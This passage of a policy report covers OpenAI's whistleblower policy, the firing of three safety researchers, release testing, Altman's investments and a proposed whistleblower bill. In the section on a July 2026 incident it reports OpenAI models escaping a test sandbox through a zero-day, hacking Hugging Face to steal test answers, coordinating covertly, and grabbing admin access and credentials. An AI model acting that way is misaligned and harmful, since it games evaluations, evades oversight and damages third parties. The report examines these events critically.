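| Company lawyers, whose duty is to OpenAI, controlled the handling of reports | The compliance team coordinates the process | Whether that team is independent of lawyers, the personnel department and executives |
| Staff could not tell what would lead to an independent investigation | AI safety concerns are a separate category with their own review | Whether the experts in the review come from outside OpenAI |
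| OpenAI did not promise to keep whistleblowers informed | OpenAI set deadlines for its first responses | Monthly updates during an investigation |
| Staff did not know who could learn a whistleblower's identity | An appendix for the European Union requires consent before OpenAI shares it | The same rule for staff elsewhere |
| The ban on retaliation might not be legally binding | None | Wording that staff could enforce |
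| OpenAI did not say how it would check that the system worked | None | Measures of performance and regular reports on use |

AIWI called the new policy the most comprehensive from any leading AI company, but there was little to compare it with. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published theirs, and Anthropic's published policy dealt with breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of new models. AIWI thought the unpublished systems were unlikely to be stronger. That is a reasonable guess, though a company could keep good procedures private.

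The doubt about whether the ban is binding bears on Warren and Trahan's question about conflicts between the handbook and a contract. American technology companies usually employ people "at will", which means that they can dismiss them at any time without giving a reason. According to AIWI, a company's policy creates no enforceable rights unless it says so explicitly and the employment contract does not disclaim them. An OpenAI employee who suffered retaliation might therefore have to rely on whistleblower statutes, which leave out many safety concerns. (A bill in Congress would cover them, but has not become law.)

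Employees can be exposed to retaliation even when a statute covers their concern. The Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty* that the Dodd-Frank Act, which set up the SEC's whistleblower rewards, does not protect people from retaliation if they report to their employer but not to the SEC. An OpenAI employee who reported only through the Integrity Line that the company was deceiving investors would not have that protection.

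For these reasons, AIWI advises staff at any AI company to see a lawyer before they report a serious concern internally. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues finding that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This does not show that reporting internally is riskier than going to the government, because if nine in ten whistleblowers go to their employer first, they would make up about the same share of cases even if both routes were equally risky.

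### How a report moves through the company

OpenAI's post and AIWI's account of the revised policy together give the following procedure:

1. An employee takes the concern to a manager, the personnel department, the compliance team or the legal team, or uses the Integrity Line, which is open day and night. Under the 2024 policy, investigators could exchange messages with an anonymous reporter, so they could ask questions without learning the person's name.
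2. OpenAI acknowledges the report within two business days.
3. The compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle possible breaches of law or policy. If the concern is about AI safety, experts on the subject and senior leaders review it, and it may go to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Examples include unsafe answers from a model, gaps in the testing for weaknesses, and breaches of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for assessing catastrophic risks.
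4. OpenAI gives the employee an update within 30 days.
5. The company may tell the board's Audit Committee about "certain issues". OpenAI reportedly set up this committee after Altman's return in 2023.
6. If the case was about retaliation, discrimination or harassment, OpenAI checks on the person again 30 to 45 days after closing it.

The board's role in this procedure is weak. OpenAI's post does not say which issues the Audit Committee must hear about, or who decides. Suppose an engineer reports that a senior executive told testers to skip part of a safety test. The people who review the report may include that executive's colleagues. They may dismiss it, and AIWI found nothing in the policy that would then let the engineer appeal or take the matter straight to the Safety and Security Committee. The policy also lacks a separate route for complaints about senior leaders, although the California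 law requires one. OpenAI may have such a route in practice, but employees would not learn of it from the policy.

The later check on the employee also has a gap, because it seems to apply only when the original complaint was about retaliation or similar treatment. The engineer's report was about safety, so the policy does not require anyone to ask a month later whether the engineer's manager has become hostile.

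### The figures Warren and Trahan wanted

OpenAI's January 2026 post describes the hotline but gives none of the figures on reports, escalations and outcomes that Warren and Trahan had requested. AIWI found no promise in the policy to report to the board, employees or the public on the system's use.

OpenAI probably has some of the figures already. AIWI notes that the California law requires companies to tell their officers and directors about whistleblowing activity every quarter. The policy does not mention this duty. The company could publish the totals without identifying anyone, at least if the numbers are not very small.

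A breakdown by subject would help explain the totals. If the hotline had received 40 reports and none had reached the board, all 40 might have been about expense claims, or the compliance team might have held back serious warnings.

Their question about whether OpenAI had punished anyone for using the hotline, "either formally or informally", is harder to answer. OpenAI could count only people who identified themselves or whom it identified. Informal penalties also leave few records, and a manager who gives a critic duller work can usually give another reason for it.

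### Two warnings that executives rejected

Employees can also write directly to executives. The two who warned about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face break-in emailed top executives, who replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. This account comes from a New York Times article, which Business Standard reprinted as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The Times reporters saw the messages, but the claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards relies on the employees' anonymous accounts.

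Their concern seems to have been justified. According to Constantin, OpenAI said on 29 October that in a replay of the incident, its new monitoring system raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the breach. OpenAI built that system after the attack and knew what it had to catch, so the replay probably overstates how well it would have performed. But the result suggests that better monitoring could have given the company time to intervene.

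A ban on retaliation would not have helped here. The article does not report that OpenAI punished either employee. They raised their concern with people who had the power to act but put the release date first. Under the revised policy, a report about gaps in testing should go to experts for review, not only to executives with a product to release. It is unclear whether anyone treated the two emails as reports under the policy.

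### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the research group that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Wang was a programme manager.

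OpenAI said at the time that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it wrote on X that it had fired them after "a thorough investigation", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It said they had broken "clear policies" and the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but did not specify them. It did not connect the dismissals with METR or the break-in.

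The three researchers gave their own account on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee, and in posts on X. Each described a different reason for the dismissal:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, but did not put in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni said OpenAI told him it had lost trust in him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. He had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to notice bad behaviour. The letter adds that he discussed this work with board members and top executives, checked in with his managers,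 and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had gained access to an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department had not done so, and the executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

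In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also denied leaking to The Information, a technology news site that had published an article on 1 September about OpenAI's new Astra model and the difficulty of monitoring it. They said the article had damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had also heard rumours about a memo to the board, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them or given them a chance to respond.

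These accounts do not contradict OpenAI's on every point. Each researcher gave one reason, while OpenAI said it had found several violations, and it may not have told the three about all of them. The researchers also wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs", which leaves open the possibility that they misunderstood what those mandates allowed.

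The sharpest disagreement is over whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". This is plausible, because OpenAI had never invited an outside group to investigate a break-in by its own agents. If they are right, Korbak could have followed the rules as they stood in August and still broken the ones managers had in mind in September. Wang's case does not depend on whether the rules were clear, since any company would forbid staff to read an executive's email without permission. The dispute in her case is over whether she did so deliberately and how OpenAI viewed the fact that she reported it.

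Koch, one of AIWI's leaders, who wrote his article with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, thinks the dismissals show that companies cannot police themselves. Altman had said on 12 September that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was a great idea. Two weeks later, Brockman signed an accord with the White House in which AI companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Two days after that, OpenAI fired the three. The dismissals conflict with Altman's statement and the accord only if OpenAI fired people for sharing information with evaluators, which the company has not said.

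### The letter from twenty House Democrats

The letter that Casar and his colleagues sent on 29 October also brought up OpenAI's reported check of the researchers' personal phones, which Constantin describes. OpenAI reportedly found that the researchers had set messages to disappear in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt then worked for Redwood Research, the other group that assessed the Hugging Face incident. The three researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

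Many people use disappearing messages simply for privacy, and the setting does not reveal what anyone wrote, though OpenAI could see it as an attempt to hide something. With the messages gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers could easily prove whether the researchers disclosed secrets. After this check, other employees who are considering an anonymous report or a call to a regulator may reasonably worry that the company will one day ask to look at their phones.

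The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions to answer by 13 November. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, including staff who had talked to safety groups or oversight bodies. In 2024, Warren and Trahan had asked only about punishment of people who used the hotline. The new question would have covered Korbak and Balesni even if neither had made a formal report.

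The House Democrats also asked Altman to promise that OpenAI would not fire whistleblowers who share safety information. OpenAI is unlikely to agree to this without exceptions. Its January post cites national security as a reason for barring staff from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. Information about how to get around a model's safeguards, for example, may be important for safety but dangerous to share. It is unclear whether OpenAI answered the letter.

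### Did OpenAI break its 2024 assurances?

To prove that OpenAI broke its ban on retaliation, the researchers would have to show that they had raised a concern the ban covers and that OpenAI fired them because of it, and neither has been established.

None of the three has said they were dismissed for reporting to the Integrity Line or a government agency. Korbak and Balesni attribute their dismissals to their contacts with outside research groups. As OpenAI describes it, its policy covers concerns that staff raise inside the company and disclosures to government agencies. METR is neither part of OpenAI nor a government agency, so the company could have fired people for talking too freely to METR without breaking the wording of its policy. This is a serious gap for safety researchers, who often work with outside experts to find out whether a concern is justified.

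OpenAI's motive is also uncertain. It fired two people who had helped investigate one of its most embarrassing failures, and it has not publicly named a rule that they broke. But METR had published its report in late August, so OpenAI could not suppress it by firing Korbak a month later. Korbak and colleagues had also feared that OpenAI might stop working with METR, but on 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four groups whose staff would assess the company's safety work from inside. Many safety researchers consider this programme far more restrictive than the access Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). These events fit a desire for tight control over what outsiders learn at least as well as a desire to punish people for raising concerns.

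OpenAI and Aschenbrenner had also disagreed about why the company fired him in 2024. Wang alluded to such cases when she wrote that the three "were not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". The similarity is a reason for suspicion, but safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most employees do, so a company that was strict about secrets would probably clash with them more often even if it didn't want to silence anyone.

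In these dismissals, OpenAI appears to have done better on another of its 2024 assurances, the promise not to enforce nondisparagement agreements. Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a four-page critical letter about a week after the company fired them, and they did not mention any threat to their equity or demand that they stay silent.

Korbak and colleagues argue that if conduct that was normal a month earlier can now lead to sudden dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". This would be true even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, because employees cannot avoid a mistake that the company will not describe. OpenAI may have legal reasons not to discuss former employees in public, but it could give the three a written explanation of their dismissals and let them decide whether to publish it. It could also set out clearly how staff may work with outside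 safety groups, as the three asked in their letter.

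## Safety testing, security and Altman's investments

Seven of the senators' twelve questions were about security, outside testing and what OpenAI does after it releases a model. The quoted parts of Kwon's reply address only three of those seven. Warren and Trahan also asked who at OpenAI could stop a release, and what protected the company from Altman's conflicts of interest. They pointed to two episodes in which OpenAI or its partner Microsoft had reportedly put a product ahead of a safety review.

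### GPT-4o's week of tests

OpenAI had recently set up a preparedness team to test new models for catastrophic risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The team rates a model from low to critical in four categories, and OpenAI's rules allow a model's release only if it is rated medium or lower with safeguards in place. GPT-4o was the first big test of this system.

Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that safety staff felt pressured to finish testing GPT-4o in time for its May launch. The Post reported that testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees, and that OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. Employees had expected the model to pass, but they objected that the company was treating its new safety procedure as an afterthought.

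A representative of the preparedness team defended the tests anonymously. He said he had seen in April that time would be short and had agreed on a fallback with Murati and other leaders. If the tests showed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The team held rehearsals and booked evaluators in several cities. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results, that the group would have little time. The representative thought one week had been enough but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to run the tests.

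Grassley's summary of the article was unfair to OpenAI in saying that employees had admitted the company "skirted" its safety protocols. The representative had used that word in a denial: "I definitely don't think we skirted on [the tests]."

GPT-4o passed the tests. OpenAI's risk report, the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), rates the model low-risk in three categories and borderline medium in the fourth, persuasion. OpenAI published it on 8 August, almost three months after the launch and the same day that Warren and Trahan wrote their letter. Hurried testers are more likely to miss a problem, so the rating does not prove that a week was long enough. The fallback plan is better evidence that OpenAI took the tests seriously, but it too would have worked only if the testers had noticed a problem.

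Held said OpenAI would allow more time for testing in future. In 2025, Windows Central reported that testers might get less than a week with another model, o3. The report relied partly on speculation about the release date, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI broke this promise.

### What the senators learned about outside testing

The table compares the seven questions in the letter from Senator Schatz's office with the parts of Kwon's reply that others have quoted or described.

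| Senators' question | Kwon's known answer |
| --- | --- |
| 5. How does OpenAI prevent the theft of its models and research? | None |
| 7. Can independent experts test its systems before release? | It consulted more than 100 outside experts on GPT-4o |
| 8. Will independent experts take part in testing and in governance, for example on the safety committee? | None on governance |
| 9. Will US agencies be able to test the next foundation model before release? | OpenAI was "moving towards an agreement" on early access for the US AI Safety Institute |
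| 10. How does OpenAI monitor released models, and what misuse has it found? | None |
| 11. Will it publish retrospective assessments of the impact of released models? | None |
| 12. How will it meet its commitments to the White House? | None |

Kwon may have said more about all of these, since his letter ran to at least six pages.

According to the system card, the more than 100 experts mentioned in the Press Herald were red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave so that the developer can fix the problem. They came from 29 countries and worked in four phases between early March and late June 2024. Ten people tested an early version in the first phase, and 65 tried the voice feature in an iPhone app in the last.

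In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o imitated the user's voice, which could help fraudsters if they learned to trigger it. In response, OpenAI added a detector that cuts off the conversation when the model departs from its approved voices.

But Kwon's figure for the number of experts does not show whether the preparedness team's tests were rushed, which was the complaint that led the senators to ask. Their footnote to question 7 cited the Washington Post article about that team's week of tests for catastrophic risks. The red teamers spent months looking mostly for other problems, such as disinformation, bias and fake voices. OpenAI had held back some audio and video features at launch, so it is less troubling that the red teaming continued for more than six weeks afterward.

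OpenAI's promises about outside testing now differ between two documents. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to working with third parties on evaluations and on tests of its safeguards. In the Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 to comply with California and European Union laws, it says only that it "may solicit and obtain input", according to a September 2026 update by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's move away from nonprofit control. The weaker promise has legal force because California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the Frontier Governance Framework, whereas the stronger promise does not.

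The system card does not provide the retrospective assessment that was missing on question 11. It discusses GPT-4o's possible effects on society, but OpenAI wrote it when few people had used the full model. A retrospective assessment would compare such predictions with what happened, for instance by reporting how often people used the model for fraud. Outsiders could then judge whether the pre-release tests had covered the right risks.

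### GPT-4 in Bing

In the other episode, in 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. The new version used GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released and the two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board had not approved. Microsoft told the British government in 2023 that the companies had set up the board's procedures in 2021. They had agreed on levels of capability above which the board would review a model before its first release or its use in another product.

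Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. It had reversed its position by August 2024, after a former OpenAI employee spoke out and reporters asked questions, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* puts the reversal after a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026, which must be too late if Warren and Trahan were right. The Madhyamam article also reports that OpenAI had advised against the test.

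If so, Microsoft was mainly responsible for skipping the review. OpenAI's own failure was that Altman did not tell its directors about it. *OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, quotes a New Yorker investigation in which an employee stopped board member Tasha McCauley as she left a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. This was one of the warning signs that led the board to fire him in 2023, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

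Kwon's letter to the senators also mentioned a Deployment Safety Board. The Indian test had shown that such a board can be bypassed, so Warren and Trahan asked what would allow a product to skip the review. No answer from OpenAI is public, but testimony at the Musk trial in 2026 suggests that the problem was not limited to Microsoft. Murati said under oath that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go to the board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "No", Peters reports in *OpenAI's former CTO Mira Murati testifies Sam Altman lied about AI safety*. A review offers little protection if the chief executive can avoid it by misreporting legal advice, but this is Murati's account of a conversation, and she had left to start her own AI company by the time she testified.

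### Could the US AI Safety Institute delay a release?

The agreement that OpenAI and the institute signed on 29 August 2024, four weeks after Kwon's letter, did not give the institute the power to delay a release, which Warren and Trahan had asked about. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the official announcement, lists three things:

- The institute would get access to major new models before and after their release.
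- It would do research with OpenAI on how to measure and reduce risks.
- It planned to suggest safety improvements.

According to Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, the agreement was not legally binding, and NIST, the institute's parent agency, did not mention any power to delay a model's release. OpenAI could therefore release a model immediately, even after being told it was dangerous.

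In July 2025 the institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used the agreement to get early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for users. OpenAI wrote that this helped the government team understand how the system was built, and that the team later searched the released version for weaknesses. The work led to concrete security improvements, according to NIST (2025). But the senators had asked about testing before release, and the team ran its attack tests once the product was public.

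The institute still has no power of its own to stop a release, and its position has weakened. No law sets out its duties, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. It has roughly 30 staff, according to KEYT. In June 2026 the Trump administration told it to pause public reports on the models it reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the agency has been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has no permanent head, and its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

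The agreement with OpenAI remains in place. The Commerce Department said in May 2026 that it had been renegotiated and still allowed testing before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But without published reports, outsiders cannot tell whether the government warned OpenAI about a model or whether the company acted on any warning.

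Other parts of the government have shown that they can hold back a model. In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and gave the government the names of the first customers. Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) reports that the company called the step voluntary and said it did not want this to become the "long-term default".

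OpenAI had no legal duty to agree, but earlier that month it had seen the Commerce Department use export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign access to two of its best models. Anthropic responded by taking both models offline.

A more regular procedure is only partly in place. On 2 June President Trump ordered agencies to create a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before a wider release. The White House put the National Security Agency in charge of assessing the risks, while OpenAI wanted the civilian centre to do it, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). The administration completed the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Dean Ball, a former AI adviser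 to Trump, described an "informal" licensing system with "no consistent rules". Under such a system, a company may face a delay without knowing what it has to fix, and the public cannot tell whether safety was the reason for the delay.

### Who can stop a release inside OpenAI

The clearest answer to Warren and Trahan's question about vetoes dates from October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this on conditions that included giving the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee the power to require safeguards and halt releases.

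The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said its requests for more information had also delayed other models, and that nobody had objected. This is the best evidence that someone at OpenAI can stop a launch. OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed or why, so it is hard to tell whether the committee found serious dangers or asked for a few more days of tests.

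Kolter is a computer science professor who sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. His role partly answers the senators' question about independent experts in governance. But the committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had its own staff. Without staff, it would depend on the company for most of its information about a model.

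### Theft, break-ins and break-outs

For question 5, on theft, the senators cited the report about the hacker who got into OpenAI's messaging systems in 2023. In question 4, they asked whether employees had raised concerns about the company's cybersecurity. Aschenbrenner says he did, in a memo to the board.

The quoted passages answer neither question. OpenAI had good reason to describe its defences only in general terms, because details would help an attacker. That reason does not apply to the question about employees, which needed only a yes or no answer.

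OpenAI's most serious known security failure since then was the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system, escaped from a closed test environment and reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw, or "zero-day". They broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking, according to Fortune (2026).

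Not For Private Gain's account suggests that OpenAI had several chances to prevent this:

1. From 12 May, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged messages on an improvised board.
2. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required".
3. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later.
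4. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

The agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's internal systems and read hundreds of stored credentials, such as passwords. The incident is relevant to question 5, even though nobody outside the company started it, because a thief would want the same access.

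It also raises doubts about the tests. In June, OpenAI said that Sol was below the "critical" level for cyberattacks. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce one that worked. Weeks later, Sol took part in a successful attack. Sol's rating was not necessarily wrong, because the unreleased system may have done the hardest part. But the tests did not show what the two models could do when many copies worked together over a long period.

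In early August, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their security practices. The next day, OpenAI said it was delaying its Astra model while it strengthened its security, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Her letter probably did not cause the delay, since it was sent only a day earlier and the attack was a sufficient reason.

OpenAI later rated Astra's cyber abilities as critical. It had promised to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached that level, because the framework did not specify the safeguards such a model would need. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not updated the framework when it made the rating, and was choosing the safeguards as it went along.

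### Altman's outside holdings

Warren and Trahan were also worried about what Altman stood to gain from OpenAI's business decisions. Citing the Wall Street Journal, they wrote that his investments were worth at least $2.8 billion and included a growing number of startups that did business with OpenAI. They named Reddit and the chip developer RainAI as examples. The House Oversight Committee (2026) later added the nuclear fusion company Helion.

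| Company | Altman's interest | OpenAI's dealings with it | Reported or expected effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit | 7.6 percent of the company | A deal to train models on Reddit's content | The share price rose 10.5 percent, adding $69 million to his stake |
| RainAI | More than $1 million invested | A letter of intent to buy $51 million of chips | Not stated |
| Helion | $375 million invested in 2021 | Altman proposed an investment of about $500 million | Helion's valuation would have risen more than sixfold, to about $35 billion |

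Warren and Trahan argued that such deals could strengthen Altman's incentive to release products quickly, whatever the risks. This link is rather weak, because Reddit's shares rose on a content deal that did not depend on when OpenAI released its next model. The more direct concern is that Altman could steer OpenAI's money to companies he partly owns, even when another supplier would be better or cheaper.

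Besides the conflicts-of-interest policy, they asked for a list of the audit committee's investigations into Altman. They also asked whether anyone had required him to sell holdings or stay out of particular decisions. The last question was the most useful, because a policy has little effect if nobody applies it to the chief executive. OpenAI does not seem to have answered publicly.

On 8 May 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman that the committee was investigating whether people used money from nonprofits to inflate the value of companies in which they had a personal interest.

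Helion shows how that could work. Investing $500 million at a $35 billion valuation would have bought only about 1.4 percent of the company. But the price of the new shares would also have set a value for the existing ones, so Altman's stake could have become worth about six times as much on paper. The price might have been fair, and the gain would not have been in cash. Still, some employees avoided an internal chat channel about the proposal because they feared their messages might end up in court. Comer also noted that Brockman held stakes in two startups backed by Altman and a share of Altman's family fund, which could make it harder for Brockman to act as a check on him.

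Comer asked for a briefing from the officer who oversees the audit committee's work on conflicts. He also asked for all documents and communications since 2015 about that committee and about OpenAI's conflict policies, and set a deadline of 22 May. Like the 2024 letters, his was a request, but he chaired a committee that was already investigating, so OpenAI had more reason to expect a subpoena if it refused. It is unclear whether the company provided the briefing or the documents.

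The attorneys general had already made conflict-of-interest rules a condition of OpenAI's restructuring. The company must have robust policies, a majority of independent directors, and a fully independent audit and risk committee. But the board decides whether a director's outside interests matter. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose which directors it counts as independent and by what standard, noting that two recent appointees run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

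## From the letters to whistleblower legislation

OpenAI's replies left its employees relying largely on the company's own promises, and three of the eight lawmakers who had written to it later turned to legislation. Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with Schatz as a cosponsor. Trahan included a whistleblower clause in a much larger AI bill she drafted with a Republican colleague in 2026. Neither bill seems to have become law by December 2026. A California law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026, but it protects fewer people.

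### The September 2024 hearing

On 17 September 2024 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned former insiders from several AI companies. Saunders, the former Superalignment researcher, testified that he no longer trusted OpenAI to make responsible decisions about AGI by itself. He also said that for long periods, gaps in the company's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Helen Toner, who was on the board that fired Altman in 2023, recommended stronger protection for whistleblowers at AI companies.

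A company with weak security for its models may not be breaking any law, so an employee who reported that weakness to the government in 2024 might have had no protection. Grassley's bill explicitly covers such reports. Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, cosponsored the bill.

### From Grassley's letter to his bill

Senator Chuck Grassley connected the bill to his 2024 letter to Altman about OpenAI's "alleged use of illegally restrictive NDAs". The letter is the only background given in his office's press release, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, and the office mentioned it again when 22 groups endorsed the bill. Kohn, the lawyer who had written to the SEC for the OpenAI whistleblowers, also endorsed the bill, as chairman of the National Whistleblower Center.

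The releases do not suggest that OpenAI's answers shaped the bill. Grassley had asked for contracts and for the number of requests employees had made to talk to the authorities, but neither release mentions that he received them. The published exit papers and the SEC complaint already gave him enough reason to legislate.

### What the bill would do

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S. 1792, would forbid employers from punishing people for making certain reports about AI. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business. An engineer at OpenAI could qualify, and so could a nurse who warned about a hospital's diagnostic software.

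The bill protects reports on two subjects:

- An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse in security that could let someone, such as a foreign government, steal or otherwise acquire AI that is at or beyond the state of the art.
- An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

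The person needs only a reasonable belief, even if it turns out to be wrong. But the second definition, read literally, requires the company to have failed to respond. An employee who reports a danger the day she discovers it, before anyone could have acted, might be in a weaker position than one who waits. A court would probably try to avoid that result because it would penalise the quickest warnings.

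Employees could take a report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. They could also go to a supervisor or to someone else in the company with the power to investigate or fix the problem, which would probably include the staff who handle Integrity Line reports. The bill would also protect people who testify or help in an official investigation.

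The bill protects disclosures to individual members of Congress, which matters for oversight letters. Warren and Trahan could not make OpenAI tell them which products had bypassed its safety protocols. Under the bill, an employee who reasonably believed that one of those cases involved a dangerous failure could have told them, and OpenAI could not lawfully have fired the employee for it.

An employee who suffered retaliation would go through the following steps:

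1. The employee complains to the Department of Labor under the procedure that already exists for airline workers. That procedure allows only 90 days to file.
2. The employee has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report.
3. If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days, and the employee did not cause the delay in bad faith, the employee can sue in federal court and have a jury trial.
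4. An employee who wins gets the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs.

LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a guide to the bill, says workers generally have six years to file. That could mislead them, because the six years apply only to the lawsuit. An employee who missed the 90-day deadline for the first complaint might never get to court.

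The bill's burden of proof may help employees more than the money it offers. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but under the bill, if she showed that her objections were a protected report and had contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove its explanation.

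An employee earning the $300,000 base salary that Business Insider reported for OpenAI would still receive twice that, $600,000, plus interest, after a year out of work. If a court also counted the $500,000 a year in equity as lost pay, the total would be $1.6 million.

Finally, the rights in the bill "may not be waived or altered by any contract". A company could not use a nondisclosure agreement to defeat an employee's claim, or make the employee go to private arbitration first. But this protects only the reports that the bill covers, so OpenAI could still ask departing staff never to criticise it in public.

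### An example: a danger that breaks no law

Suppose an engineer finds in testing that a new model can help an attacker disrupt a city's water supply. Her managers add a filter she considers easy to get around, and they release the model. The company says nothing false to the public or its investors. She reports the test results to the Department of Commerce, and the company fires her for it.

In 2024 she would probably have had no claim. California's general whistleblower statute covered only reports of legal violations, and she had none to report. Neither Rule 21F-17 nor the protection for federal employees applied to her. According to Sayidali and colleagues, most state laws have the same gap as California's, but New York's does not, so she might have been better protected in a New York office than in San Francisco.

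Under Grassley's bill, she would have a good case. Her report went to a government agency and described a specific danger to the public, and she had test results to show that her belief was reasonable. The company would probably argue that the filter was an appropriate response, but she would only have to prove that she had good reason to think it was inadequate, not that it actually was.

Her case would be weaker if she had no test results and feared that some future model might escape human control. Bullock and Arnold expect that the bill would not protect warnings about highly speculative harms. Sayidali and colleagues are more optimistic, and point out that courts have not required a catastrophe before a danger counts as substantial and specific. Both could be right, since a danger can be specific without being catastrophic.

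### The case for the bill

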